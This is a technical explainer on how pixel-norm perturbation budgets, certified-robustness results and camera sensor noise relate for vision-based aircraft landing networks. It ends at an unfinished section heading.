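# Pixel-norm perturbation budgets and physical threats to aircraft cameras

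## What does a pixel-norm budget limit, and what does an aircraft camera record?

Vision-based landing uses a camera and image-processing software to work out where an aircraft is relative to a runway during its approach. Aircraft can already land themselves, but the existing method is expensive to install and maintain and slows airport traffic, as Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues explain in *LARD* (2023), the paper behind a public dataset of runway images. Satellite navigation is an alternative, but it can be jammed. A camera needs neither ground equipment nor a satellite signal. In *LARD 2.0* (2025), a talk on the dataset's second version, Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues also cite pilots' workload, since human error causes most landing accidents, and the chance that the only pilot on board might become incapacitated.

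Most published vision-based landing systems work in stages. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. A neural network finds the runway and draws a box around it, software crops the picture around the box, and a second network marks the runway's corners or edges in the crop. A solver then calculates a position from those marks. The solver can use ordinary geometry, with no training. It solves the Perspective-n-Point problem, which *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) defines as finding a camera's position and orientation from a set of points whose coordinates are known both in the image and on the ground. Some newer designs merge the two networks. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) uses a single network from the YOLO family of fast object detectors, which outputs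 the box and the corners in one pass.

Small errors in locating the runway's corners in an image become large errors in the aircraft's estimated position. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, ran a solver on 1,000 runway images and found a median position error of about 70 m with exact corners and about 201 m with corners marked by a YOLO network. The two nearest corners also leave the frame late in the approach, so Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, train a network to mark the runway's edge lines as well. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) avoided relying on corners for both reasons in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on a system that flew eighteen test approaches.

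Like other image networks, the networks in these systems can produce badly wrong outputs when a picture has been altered by a carefully chosen change too small for a person to see. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. One response is to prove that no change below a stated size can have this effect, and most such proofs measure the size of a change with a pixel norm.

### Norms, norm balls and certificates

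An ordinary 8-bit pixel holds a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and one step on this scale is called a grey level. Researchers usually divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1, which makes one grey level 1/255, or about 0.004.

Suppose a picture has only four pixels, with grey levels of 60, 120, 120 and 200, and every pixel is raised by 3. The L-infinity norm of this change is the largest change to any single pixel, which is 3 grey levels. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(9 + 9 + 9 + 9) = 6. If only the last pixel is raised, by 6, the L2 norm is still 6, but the L-infinity norm is 6 instead of 3. An L-infinity limit of 3 therefore allows the first change and rules out the second, while an L2 limit of 6 allows both.

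In symbols, with δ for the list of changes to n pixel values:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The two norms satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞. The factor √n is small for four pixels but very large for a camera image.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change that a robustness claim covers. All the pictures within that budget of a starting picture form a norm ball. For the four-pixel picture and an L-infinity budget of 3 grey levels, each pixel can take seven values, so the ball holds 7⁴ = 2,401 pictures and a computer could try every one. Research on image classifiers commonly uses a budget of 8/255. At that budget, the number of pictures in the ball around a 2048 by 2048 pixel picture has more than five million digits.

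A certificate replaces that infeasible search with a proof that the network's output stays acceptable for every picture in the ball. A picture's certified radius is the largest budget certified for it so far. What a certificate guarantees depends on how "acceptable" is defined. It could mean that the box still overlaps the runway, or that each corner stays within a few pixels of its true place. Theau and Ducoffe, who searched for failures and did not try to prove their absence, counted any position error up to 1,000 m as safe, which is a very loose standard for an aircraft 3 km out.

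In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out two limits that matter for cameras. A certificate holds only around the particular pictures it was computed for. Most work with norm budgets also assumes, often implicitly, that an attacker edits the network's input directly. With a runway camera, a good deal of physics and electronics lies between the scene and that input.

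### The reference approach

A pixel budget can be converted into metres and amounts of light only for a specific camera and scene. In the reference approach, the aircraft is on the runway's centreline, 3 km before the threshold (the start of the landing surface), descending at 3 degrees. The runway is 45 m wide and 3,000 m long, on flat ground. The camera is level and takes a monochrome 8-bit image of 2048 by 2048 pixels. Each pixel spans 0.2 milliradian (one milliradian covers 1 m at a distance of 1 km), so the whole frame spans about 23 degrees. Pixel values are proportional to the light that reaches the sensor.

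Balduzzi and colleagues designed their system to work between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles (about 0.6 to 3.7 km) from the runway, and one of their test runways measured 1,829 by 46 m. The second version of LARD covers distances from 280 to 6,000 m.

A pixel that spans 0.2 milliradian covers 0.0002 × 3,000 = 0.6 m across the runway at the threshold, 3 km away. The camera views the ground there at a grazing angle of 3 degrees, so the same pixel covers 0.6 / sin 3° ≈ 11.5 m along the runway. At the far end, 6 km away, the grazing angle is half as large and a pixel covers 1.2 m by about 46 m.

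The threshold is therefore 45 / 0.6 = 75 pixels wide in the image, and the far end is 37.5 pixels wide. The camera is 3,000 × tan 3° ≈ 157 m above the ground, so the threshold is about 52 milliradians below horizontal and the far end about 26. The 3 km runway spans 131 rows of pixels between them. It appears as a trapezoid with an area of (75 + 37.5) / 2 × 131 ≈ 7,400 pixels, less than 0.2% of the image's 4,194,304.

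These numbers assume that the reference path meets the ground at the threshold, whereas real aircraft aim for a point about 300 m beyond it, as Ducoffe and colleagues note. Moving the aiming point there would raise the camera to about 173 m and shorten the pixel's footprint along the runway from 11.5 to 10.4 m. The lens has a much larger effect. The sample scenario in Bougacha and colleagues' paper has 1024 pixels across a 60-degree view, or about 1.1 milliradians per pixel near the centre. With that camera, the same threshold would be 13 pixels wide, and the whole runway would fill about 230 pixels.

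If a solver estimated distance from the threshold's width alone, an error of one pixel at 3,000 m would change the estimate by about 40 m. A width of 75 pixels puts the aircraft at 3,000 m, and a width of 76 puts it at about 2,960 m.

A certificate for one picture is also narrow. When the aircraft has flown 100 m closer, the runway threshold has widened from 75 pixels to 77.6, and each side of the runway has moved outwards by more than a pixel. If the runway differs from the grass by 40 grey levels, pixels along the edge change by 40, five times the customary budget of 8. The new picture is therefore outside the ball around the old one and needs its own certificate.

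### From the runway to the network input

Light from the runway crosses 3 km of air, which removes some of it and adds scattered daylight. The camera lens then spreads each point of light slightly, usually over more than one pixel. A norm ball doesn't account for that blur. It includes patterns in which neighbouring pixels alternate between +8 and −8, even if no real scene and lens could produce them.

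The sensor collects light for as long as the exposure lasts, so changing the exposure multiplies pixel values, whereas a norm budget limits how much is added to them. A 4% longer exposure raises a pixel value of 50 to 52 and a value of 200 to 208. With a budget of 8, the brighter pixel has reached the limit and the darker one has used only a quarter of it.

The camera on Balduzzi and colleagues' test aircraft had a fixed aperture and an exposure time capped at 5 milliseconds, which made its pictures darker than the scene looked to people on board. In evening light, the FAA's pilots reported that they could see a runway the system had failed to detect. The report's sample requirements for the network cover pictures with a brightness between 30 and 140, apparently on the 8-bit scale. That range is 110 grey levels wide, so a ball of radius 8 around one picture covers only a small part of the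 lighting the network has to handle.

The sensor's output still has to be processed into a picture. According to *RawVLA* (2026), a paper on robot cameras, the first steps are to subtract the signal that the sensor gives in darkness, divide by the largest usable signal, and, for a colour camera, fill in the two colours that each pixel did not measure. *RAW-Adapter* (2024) lists further steps that typical cameras apply, including noise reduction, white balance, tone curves and sharpening, and notes that many of them are designed more for how the picture looks than for machine vision. A monochrome camera can skip the colour steps but may still apply a tone curve.

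The most common tone curve is a gamma curve, which brightens dark areas so that they get more of the available grey levels. For a pixel at 10% of the largest signal, 8 more grey levels correspond to 31% more light without a gamma curve, but about 20% more under the standard sRGB curve, which most ordinary image files use. For a pixel at 80%, they correspond to 4% more light without the curve and 8% more with it. Two certificates with the same budget of 8/255, one for each kind of image, therefore cover different changes in light. The sRGB certificate covers smaller changes in dark areas and larger ones in bright areas such as white paint.

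Experiments indicate that camera processing also affects attacks. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) perturbed the raw sensor reading, before it reached the camera's processing chip. They could fool the classifier behind one chosen chip 92% of the time while mostly leaving the same classifier unaffected behind other chips. The processing can erase, amplify or create a pattern, so a budget on the raw reading has no fixed equivalent at the network input. Robustness tests have tended to overlook this processing. According to the *RAW-Adapter* benchmark (2025), most previous tests corrupted finished sRGB images.

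The next step is rounding to 8 bits. Many sensors measure more finely than that: a 12-bit sensor has 4,096 steps, about 16 for every grey level, so a change of a few raw steps may disappear in the rounding or may push a pixel to the next level. An L-infinity ball of radius under 1/255 around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image, because changing any pixel by even one grey level exceeds the budget. A certificate of that size can still be meaningful later in the pipeline, because cropping and resizing produce in-between values.

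Resizing is the last big change. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains that the crop has to contain the whole runway but be small enough that interpolation does not blur the corners. Balduzzi and colleagues enlarge the detector's box to three times its size and shrink the result to 128 by 128 pixels. In the reference approach, the box is 75 by 131 pixels. If "three times" applies to each side, the crop is 225 by 393 pixels, and each pixel of the network input covers about 5.4 camera pixels.

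If resizing takes a plain average, raising every camera pixel by 8 grey levels raises every input pixel by 8. But if only one of the averaged camera pixels changes, it can change by about 43 levels before the input pixel changes by 8. Random changes of opposite sign partly cancel, so averaging reduces sensor noise. A budget of 8/255 at the network input therefore allows much larger changes to scattered camera pixels than the same budget applied to the camera image.

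Software then scales the pixel values, at its simplest by dividing them by 255. Many networks also subtract an average and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) becomes 0.125, which a reader who missed this step would mistake for 32 grey levels instead of 8.

### Why an L2 figure needs a pixel count

An L-infinity budget of 8/255 sets the same limit on each pixel value whatever the size of the image, but the meaning of an L2 budget depends on how many values the image has. If all n values change by ε, the L2 length of the change is ε√n. For the reference image, √n is 2,048, so a change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 length of 2,048 × 0.0314 ≈ 64. The same change to every value of a smaller image has a smaller L2 length.

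| Image | Pixel values | L2 length of 8/255 on every value | An L2 budget of 1 spread evenly, in grey levels per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway pixels of the reference image | about 7,400 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Colour crop, 128 × 128 (Balduzzi and colleagues) | 49,152 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| Colour image, 1024 × 1024 (Bougacha and colleagues) | 3,145,728 | 56 | 0.14 |
| Reference image, monochrome | 4,194,304 | 64 | 0.12 |
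| Colour image, 2448 × 2648 (Ducoffe and colleagues) | 19,446,912 | 138 | 0.06 |

A colour image has three values per pixel, so the reference image in colour would come to 111 instead of 64. Padding also raises the count. Fritsch and colleagues scale their images and pad them vertically to 1024 by 1024. For a 16:9 frame, about 44% of the padded image would be blank. Nothing in the scene can change those pixels, but an L2 ball gives them the same weight as pixels that show the runway.

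An L2 budget also does not limit where the change goes. In the reference image, a budget of 1 could shift every pixel by an eighth of a grey level, which is too little for 8-bit storage to record. The same budget could instead turn one black pixel white, or shift a block of 10 by 10 pixels by about 25 grey levels. At the threshold, such a block covers 6 m by 115 m of ground.

The runway's contrast with the grass limits the budget that a sound certificate can cover. Suppose again that the runway differs from the grass by 40 grey levels, evenly along its length. Changing its 7,400 pixels to match the grass has an L2 norm of about 13.5. A ball of that radius contains a picture with no runway in it, and a network that still reports one there is wrong, so no sound certificate for detecting this runway can reach an L2 budget of 13.5. The figure of 64 is nearly five times larger, even though it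 describes a change of only 8 grey levels per pixel. An L-infinity certificate must also stay below 20/255, because moving the runway and the grass 20 levels towards each other makes them identical.

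## How large are the budgets certified so far for aircraft vision networks?

In 2024, a team from Airbus and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, obtained certificates for a runway detector against L-infinity perturbations of up to about a fifth of one grey level. In the reference image, the runway's contrast with the grass keeps any sound L-infinity certificate below 20 grey levels.

The detector, which the team calls a toy model, is a small network that outputs the four coordinates of a box around the runway. The test set was about 40 LARD images of 256 by 256 pixels. A box counted as stable if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box stayed at 0.5 or more. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

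The team proved every box stable at a per-pixel budget of 0.0002 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 0.05 of a grey level. The share fell to 97.2% at 0.0004 (0.10 of a grey level), 75% at 0.0006 (0.15) and 27.8% at 0.0008 (0.20), and no box passed at 0.001 (0.26). The three intermediate percentages fit 35, 27 and 10 boxes out of 36, so one box changes the share by almost three percentage points.

Rounding a pixel to a whole number can change it by up to half a grey level. If rounding errors spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5, about 40% of pixels have an error of 0.2 or less, but an L-infinity certificate applies only if all 65,536 pixels stay within the budget. A certificate around a stored 8-bit picture therefore doesn't cover the unrounded readings the picture came from. Resizing averages out some of this error, but storing the resized picture in 8 bits adds rounding error again. For a pixel at grey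 level 100, a shift of 0.2 grey levels is a 0.2% change in light.

The budgets are this small even though the test for a stable box is lenient. In the reference image, the runway's box is 75 by 131 pixels. A box of the same size shifted 25 pixels sideways, or 15 m at the threshold, still has an IoU of 0.5 with the original. That would be a serious error in a position estimate, but it is tolerable in a box that only decides where to crop. Balduzzi and colleagues' crop is three times the size of the box, so it would still contain the runway.

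### Bound propagation

With the same network and images, the share of boxes certified at 0.0004 ranged from zero to 97.2%, depending on the method of proof. A verifier of this kind calculates a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible output but may extend beyond the worst one. The proof succeeds only if the whole range is acceptable.

The cheapest way to get such a range is interval bound propagation (IBP). Each pixel starts as an interval from x − ε to x + ε, and the verifier works out the lowest and highest value of every neuron, layer by layer. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the rule for the first layer. With W for the layer's weights and x₀ for the original picture, and leaving out the layer's constant term:

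centre = W · x₀  and  distance from the centre to either end = |W| · ε

|W| means the weights with their minus signs removed. Take a neuron that detects an edge by adding three pixels on the right and subtracting three on the left. With a budget of 0.1 of a grey level, its value can move by up to 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 either way. The next layer widens these intervals again. If every layer tripled the width, ten layers would turn 0.1 of a grey level into about 5,900.

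Much of that growth is an artefact of treating neurons as independent. Suppose two neurons always carry the same value, which lies somewhere between −1 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but the two intervals alone only show that it lies between −2 and 2. A tighter method called CROWN keeps a formula for each neuron in terms of the input pixels, so that shared terms cancel.

The formulas have to be linear, but most networks contain a nonlinear step, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the verifier can't determine whether a neuron's input is positive or negative, it bounds the ReLU between two straight lines, and the gap between them loosens the bounds on later layers.

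For the runway detector, interval bounds alone never certified a box. At a budget of 0.0004, a hybrid of intervals and CROWN certified 8.3% of boxes. Full CROWN certified 97.2% when the team bounded the IoU formula as a whole, but only 25% when it bounded the formula's operations one at a time. When a box fails certification at 0.0008, bound propagation therefore doesn't show whether the network is fragile or the bounds are too loose.

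### Complete verifiers and the taxiway classifier

A complete verifier can tell them apart, given enough time. When its bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into two cases, for example by whether a certain neuron's input is negative or positive. In each case that neuron's ReLU is a straight line, so it adds no slack to the bounds. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found an image on which the network fails. The number of cases can double with each neuron it splits, so researchers set a time limit and leave some problems unresolved.

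In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) applied the complete verifier Marabou to an Airbus prototype network with about 8,000 ReLUs. The network classifies pictures taken from a taxiing aircraft as aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. The team cropped 224 by 224 pixels around each object and shrank the crop to 32 by 32. They tried to certify the 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures (85.3%) that the network labelled correctly, allowing up to 6.25 hours per query and 80 hours per picture. The results for per-pixel noise cover the 1,097 pictures whose analysis finished within the limit.

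| Per-pixel budget | In grey levels | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 235 (21.4%) | 325 (29.6%) | 537 (49.0%) |
| 0.10 | 25.5 | 14 (1.3%) | 829 (75.6%) | 254 (23.2%) |
| 0.15 | 38.25 | 4 (0.4%) | 1,036 (94.4%) | 57 (5.2%) |
| 0.20 | 51 | 2 (0.2%) | 1,087 (99.1%) | 8 (0.7%) |

The smallest of these budgets is more than 60 times the largest one certified for the runway detector, but the task is much easier. The object is already centred, the network chooses among only four labels, and the input has 1,024 pixels instead of 65,536. Even so, a budget of 12.75 grey levels is certified for only about a fifth of the correctly classified pictures, or 17.5% of the whole test set. Much of this weakness is real. For almost 30% of the pictures, Marabou found an altered version that the network mislabels, even though no pixel differs from the original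 by more than 12.75 grey levels.

Proof time also limits the budget. A successful proof took five minutes on average at 12.75 grey levels and 31 minutes at 25.5. Elboher and colleagues tested no noise budget between zero and 12.75, so the budget at which most pictures would pass is somewhere in that range.

### The network that marks the corners

A typical landing system first draws a box around the runway and then marks points on it, and the second stage has been certified only for much smaller budgets. In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, a collaboration that included Boeing, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) verified a keypoint network. The Airbus and ONERA team compared those results with its own and reported that the largest noise budget at which every test succeeded was 0.00000001 (10⁻⁸) for the keypoint network, against 0.0002 for the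 box detector.

On the 0 to 1 scale, 10⁻⁸ is less than three millionths of a grey level. Neural network software commonly stores values as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits. When 10⁻⁸ is added to a pixel brighter than about grey level 64, the sum rounds back to the same stored number, so for those pixels the certificate covers no change that this format can represent.

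A budget that has to hold for every test depends on the most fragile one, so 10⁻⁸ understates the budget the network could be certified for on an average image. In the same comparison, neither network passed any test at a budget of 0.001, or about a quarter of a grey level. The keypoint network's typical radius lies between 10⁻⁸ and 0.001.

The Airbus and ONERA team combined the two stages by taking the smaller of their budgets, a method it called naive. It does not account for the crop moving if noise moves the box, which gives the second network a shifted picture. In the reference approach, with a crop resized as in Balduzzi and colleagues' system, each input pixel is about 1.8 camera pixels wide. Moving the crop sideways by one camera pixel can therefore change an input pixel on the runway's edge by about 23 grey levels, out of the 40 that separate runway from grass. A proof for the whole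 system would have to cover every crop that the first stage might produce.

### Changes that affect the whole picture

Researchers have certified far larger changes when all the pixels have to change together, as in a brightness perturbation, which adds the same amount to every pixel. The output of the edge-detecting neuron described above can change by 6 when each pixel changes independently by up to 1, but it stays the same when every pixel rises by 1, because the additions and subtractions cancel. Only one number varies, so a verifier can also divide its range into slices and check each one separately. Elboher and colleagues built the brightness perturbation into the network by adding an input layer with a single extra neuron, which feeds the same shift into every pixel.

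The newest results for runway detectors cover only changes of this type. In *IoUCert*, Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026) used a complete verifier on two standard detector designs: the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD), which predicts boxes of many sizes in one pass, and YOLOv3-tiny, a small YOLO model. They trained both on LARD and replaced some layers to make the proofs easier. For each network they picked 50 pictures that it handled correctly.

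The table converts each brightness budget to grey levels, on the assumption that every study adds it on the 0 to 1 scale.

| Network | Size | Input | Pictures | Brightness change in grey levels, with share certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus and ONERA runway detector | toy model | 256 × 256 | 36 | 1.0: 94.4%; 1.5: 86.1%; 2.0: 66.7% |
| Taxiway classifier (Elboher and colleagues) | about 8,000 ReLUs | 32 × 32 | 1,097 | 25.5: 97.8%; 51: 95.2%; 127.5: 87.3% |
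| SSD (Brückner and colleagues) | 11.3 million parameters | 128 × 128 | 50 | 2.6: 96%; 25.5: 80%; 76.5: 18% |
| YOLOv3-tiny (Brückner and colleagues) | 8.7 million parameters | 64 × 64 | 50 | 25.5: 100%; 76.5: 100%; 127.5: 94% |
| YOLOv3-tiny (Brückner and colleagues) | 8.7 million parameters | 128 × 128 | 50 | 25.5: 100%; 76.5: 84%; 127.5: 80% |

The larger brightness budgets need care because a real camera clips at 255. If a pixel at 200 becomes 76 levels brighter, a camera records 255, but the formula that Elboher and colleagues use gives 276. Their certificate therefore covers an image that no camera could record and omits the clipped image that it would record. The same must be true of Brückner and colleagues' most extreme result, in which the smaller YOLOv3-tiny passed for 28 of 50 pictures with a budget of 1.0, the whole scale. With clipping, a picture brightened that much would be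 plain white, with no runway to find. A brightness certificate is realistic only until the brightest part of the scene saturates.

Studies define contrast differently. The Airbus and ONERA team multiplies every pixel by the same factor, as a longer exposure does before any clipping. It certified 82.5% of boxes for a change of 1%, 58.8% for 2% and 38.1% for 3%. On a pixel at 200, a 3% change is 6 grey levels. The 4% longer exposure in the first section's example would exceed all three budgets.

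Elboher and colleagues change the contrast by stretching or squeezing pixel values around a fixed grey level of about 66. A 10% change moves a pixel at 200 by about 13 levels and leaves a pixel at 66 unchanged. They certified 96.3% of 1,145 pictures at 10%, 73.3% at 50% and 21% at 90%. YOLOv3-tiny, a larger network, was certified on all 50 pictures at 10% and on 40 of them at 50%. At 100%, none of Brückner and colleagues' networks was certified on any picture. This is correct, because the allowed changes then include removing all contrast, and no network can detect a runway that has vanished.

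They also certified motion blur over five pixels. With the blur at full strength, the larger YOLOv3-tiny passed on 44 to 49 of the 50 pictures, depending on the blur's direction. None of the YOLOv3-tiny runs with average pooling hit the time limit, so every failure in those runs came from an actual counterexample. In one YOLOv3 example, the perturbation reduced the predicted box's IoU with the true runway from 0.89 to 0.11.

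Brückner and colleagues report no results for per-pixel noise, so neither of these standard detectors has a certified noise budget. They cite a YOLO-based runway detector that Nirala and Sarkar certified in 2025, and group it with earlier work on toy models.

For the taxiway classifier, Elboher and colleagues proved 235 pictures safe against noise of 12.75 grey levels. When they also allowed a brightness change of 25.5 grey levels, the number fell to 194.

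### Input size, network size and training

If a network's score depends about equally on each of n pixels, noise that pushes every pixel in its worst direction changes the score in proportion to n. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples n. The reference image has 256 times as many pixels as a 128 by 128 input and 4,096 times as many as the taxiway classifier's input.

Even for brightness, where only one number varies, the larger YOLOv3-tiny input was harder to certify than the smaller one. At a budget of 25.5 grey levels, proofs took 191 seconds on average for the larger input and 20 for the smaller. At 76.5 grey levels, eight pictures failed with the larger input and none with the smaller. But the larger input made the detector much more accurate, with a mean average precision (a standard detection score) of 98.8% against 86.6%, counting a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5.

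A landing system also can't shrink the picture freely, because the runway would cover too few pixels. If software reduced the whole reference image to 128 by 128, the runway threshold would be less than 5 pixels wide, and at 64 by 64 it would be a little over 2. For their 64 by 64 network, Brückner and colleagues cropped the LARD pictures so that the runway measured at least 10 pixels. Their certificates therefore apply only after something else has roughly located the runway.

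Deeper and wider networks have more neurons that could be on either side of zero, and each one adds slack to the bounds or a case to split. Many detectors also use max pooling, which keeps the largest of a small group of values and needs the same sort of approximation as a ReLU. Average pooling is linear, so a verifier can represent it exactly. Brückner and colleagues trained the 64 by 64 YOLOv3-tiny with each kind of pooling. At a brightness budget of 76.5 grey levels, they certified all 50 pictures with average pooling and 15 with max pooling, and 33 of the max-pooling runs hit the 30-minute limit. The detection scores were nearly the same, at 86.6% and 86.9%.

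They also ran the Airbus and ONERA team's earlier IoU bounds in their own verifier. Their new bounds were more than 50% tighter, but total proof times on SSD and YOLOv2 (an older YOLO version) mostly differed by only a few percent. Given enough time, a complete verifier can make up for loose bounds by splitting more often, but splitting becomes the obstacle when thousands of pixels vary independently.

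Changing how networks are trained may raise certified budgets more than improving the proofs. Interval bounds depend on the network's weights, so smaller or better arranged weights give narrower intervals for the same ε. Certified training calculates these bounds during training and penalises the network when they are too wide. By 2019, networks trained for robustness had reached 68.2% certified accuracy at 2 grey levels on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs. That budget is ten times the runway detector's largest, but the networks only had to choose a label, not place a box. The Airbus and ONERA team left certified training of its detector to future work, and Brückner and colleagues used ordinary training.

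Another approach limits how strongly a network can respond to any change in its input. A network with Lipschitz constant L changes its output by at most L times the L2 norm of the input change. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. When such a network scores the right label 1 higher than any other, no input change with an L2 norm below 0.5 can alter its prediction, because each score moves by less than 0.5. This certificate can be computed from the scores alone, without a search. For a 128 by 128 colour crop, an L2 norm of 0.5 spread evenly is about 0.6 of a grey level per value.

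Detectors are harder to treat this way. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, built a version of SSD with these limits on its layers and tested it on LARD, among other datasets. They limited the part that scores objects but not the part that places boxes, because it is still unclear how well networks with these limits can predict coordinates. Matching boxes by IoU and discarding duplicates add further difficulties. The team judges certified defences for object detection to be at an early stage.

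Their results therefore show robustness to attacks but include no certificates. On LARD and a driving dataset, the limits improved robustness and mostly preserved accuracy on clean images. In one illustration, an attack with an L2 budget of 2 made the ordinary SSD miss objects that the constrained network still detected. On a 300 by 300 colour image, a common input size for SSD, that budget amounts to about one grey level per value if spread evenly. Surviving the attacks tried is weaker evidence than a proof, because a stronger attack could still succeed at the same budget.

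A third option is to accept a guarantee that holds with some probability. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, estimate the range of a network's outputs under randomly drawn perturbations, then formally check the step that discards duplicate boxes for all outputs in that range. Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that this method handles larger networks, but say that its certificates are unsound even for small ones. Random draws are a reasonable model of noise, but they are much less informative about an attacker, who looks for the rare image that random draws would almost never produce.

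## Does ordinary sensor noise fit inside a certified budget?

The Airbus and ONERA team's largest certified budget for its runway detector was about 0.2 grey levels per pixel. In daylight, noise in an ordinary industrial camera shifts a typical pixel by 1 to 2 grey levels, so two pictures of the same scene taken a moment apart differ by more than the certificate covers. The detector may still work on both pictures, depending on which pixel changes make it fail and how many camera pixels the software averages into each input pixel.

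### Where the noise comes from

During an exposure, photons strike each pixel of a camera sensor, and between about half and nine tenths of them, depending on the sensor, free an electron. The electronics then convert the collected charge into a number. Even under perfectly steady light, photons arrive at random moments, so the electron count varies from one picture to the next, which is called photon shot noise. Its variance equals the average count, so a pixel that collects 5,000 electrons on average has a standard deviation of √5,000 ≈ 71 electrons. A better sensor can't remove this noise, because it comes from the light itself.

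Reading out the charge adds read noise, usually a few electrons regardless of brightness. Converting the result to a whole number adds a rounding error. Heat also frees electrons, but too few to matter much at short exposures. A sample data sheet from the European Machine Vision Association (EMVA, 2016) lists about 6 per second, or 0.03 in the 5 milliseconds that Balduzzi and colleagues allowed their camera.

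Pixels also differ permanently from one another, an effect often called fixed-pattern noise. Some read slightly high in darkness, and some are slightly more sensitive to light. On the same data sheet, the dark offsets have a standard deviation of 0.76 electrons and the sensitivities vary by 0.48%. At 5,000 electrons, the sensitivity differences come to 24 electrons, about a third of the shot noise.

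Manufacturers measure all this with the association's standard, EMVA 1288 (EMVA, 2021). A tester photographs an evenly lit surface twice at the same exposure and subtracts one picture from the other. The fixed pattern cancels, and the variance of the difference is twice the variance of the random noise. The tester repeats this at many exposures and plots the noise variance against the average pixel value. If the sensor responds in proportion to light, the points fall on a straight line. The line's slope is K, the number of grey values per electron, and its height at zero light gives the read noise.

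For a pixel that collects N electrons on average and has a read noise of σ electrons, the variance of the pixel value is:

variance = K² · (N + σ²) + 1/12

The 1/12 is the variance of the rounding error, in squared steps of the pixel scale. The formula omits fixed-pattern noise because that noise doesn't change between pictures.

### Daylight, dusk and night

Suppose the reference camera's pixels hold 10,000 electrons when full, with a read noise of 2 electrons, and a full pixel is recorded as 255. K is then 255 / 10,000 = 0.0255 grey levels per electron. A half-full pixel has a noise of √(5,000 + 4) ≈ 71 electrons, or 0.007 on the 0 to 1 scale and 1.8 grey levels. Rounding to 8 bits barely changes this. The noise is 0.8 grey levels at a tenth of full scale and 2.6 at full scale.

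If all 4,194,304 pixels of the reference image are half full, the noise has an L2 length of about 0.007 × 2,048 ≈ 14.5. About one pixel deviates by more than 5.2 standard deviations, or 9 grey levels, and around 40 deviate by more than 8 grey levels. The chance that a frame has no pixel deviating by more than 8 is less than one in a quadrillion, so ordinary daylight noise practically always pushes the frame outside an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 around the noiseless picture. A certificate computed around a real photograph is centred on an image that already contains noise, and two noisy frames differ by √2 times as much as one frame differs from the noiseless scene.

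The assumed sensor is typical. Basler's *EMVA Data Overview*, a June 2026 list of the company's monochrome industrial cameras, includes many sensors that hold about 10,000 electrons. One of them, the CMV4000, has 2048 by 2048 pixels. The first four rows below use Basler's figures. The last row is for the higher-charge mode of a camera that FLIR's *EMVA 1288 Imaging Performance* lists with two operating modes. The noise columns follow from the formula for a pixel at half scale, without rounding.

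| Sensor | Electrons at saturation | Read noise (electrons) | Daylight noise (grey levels) | Noise with 1/16 of the light (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT9J003 | 2,800 | 6 | 3.5 | 16 |
| IMX250 | 10,700 | 2 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| CMV4000 | 11,900 | 14 | 1.7 | 8.2 |
| OG05C | 33,800 | 13 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| FLIR camera, high-capacity mode | 98,654 | 23 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Even the last sensor has three times as much noise as the runway detector's largest certified budget.

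The right-hand column represents dusk. A camera on a moving aircraft can't lengthen its exposure much without blurring the picture, so it raises its gain instead, which multiplies the signal before it is converted to a number. As *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025) explains, gain multiplies the noise by the same factor and leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. Raising the gain helps only against noise that arises after the amplifier. In the noise formula in *AdaptiveAE* (2025), a paper on choosing exposure settings, shot noise and read noise scale with the gain, but the converter's own noise does not.

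At dusk, with a sixteenth of the light and 16 times the gain, the reference camera's picture is as bright as before, but a half-scale pixel holds about 312 electrons. Its noise is √(312 + 4) ≈ 18 electrons, or 7.3 grey levels. The noise's L2 length over the whole image rises to about 58, and 27% of pixels deviate by more than 8 grey levels. Increasing read noise from 2 to 14 electrons adds 2% to the total noise in daylight and 27% at dusk.

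At night, apart from the lights, much of the ground may return only a few electrons per pixel, too few for the noise to follow a symmetrical bell curve. *DiffPhysCam* (2025), a camera simulator, uses a bell curve for shot noise and notes that this is acceptable only when enough photons arrive. A pixel that averages 5 electrons will collect 15 or more about 20 times as often as the bell curve predicts. The bell curve also allows negative counts, which are impossible.

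### Why the length of the noise is misleading

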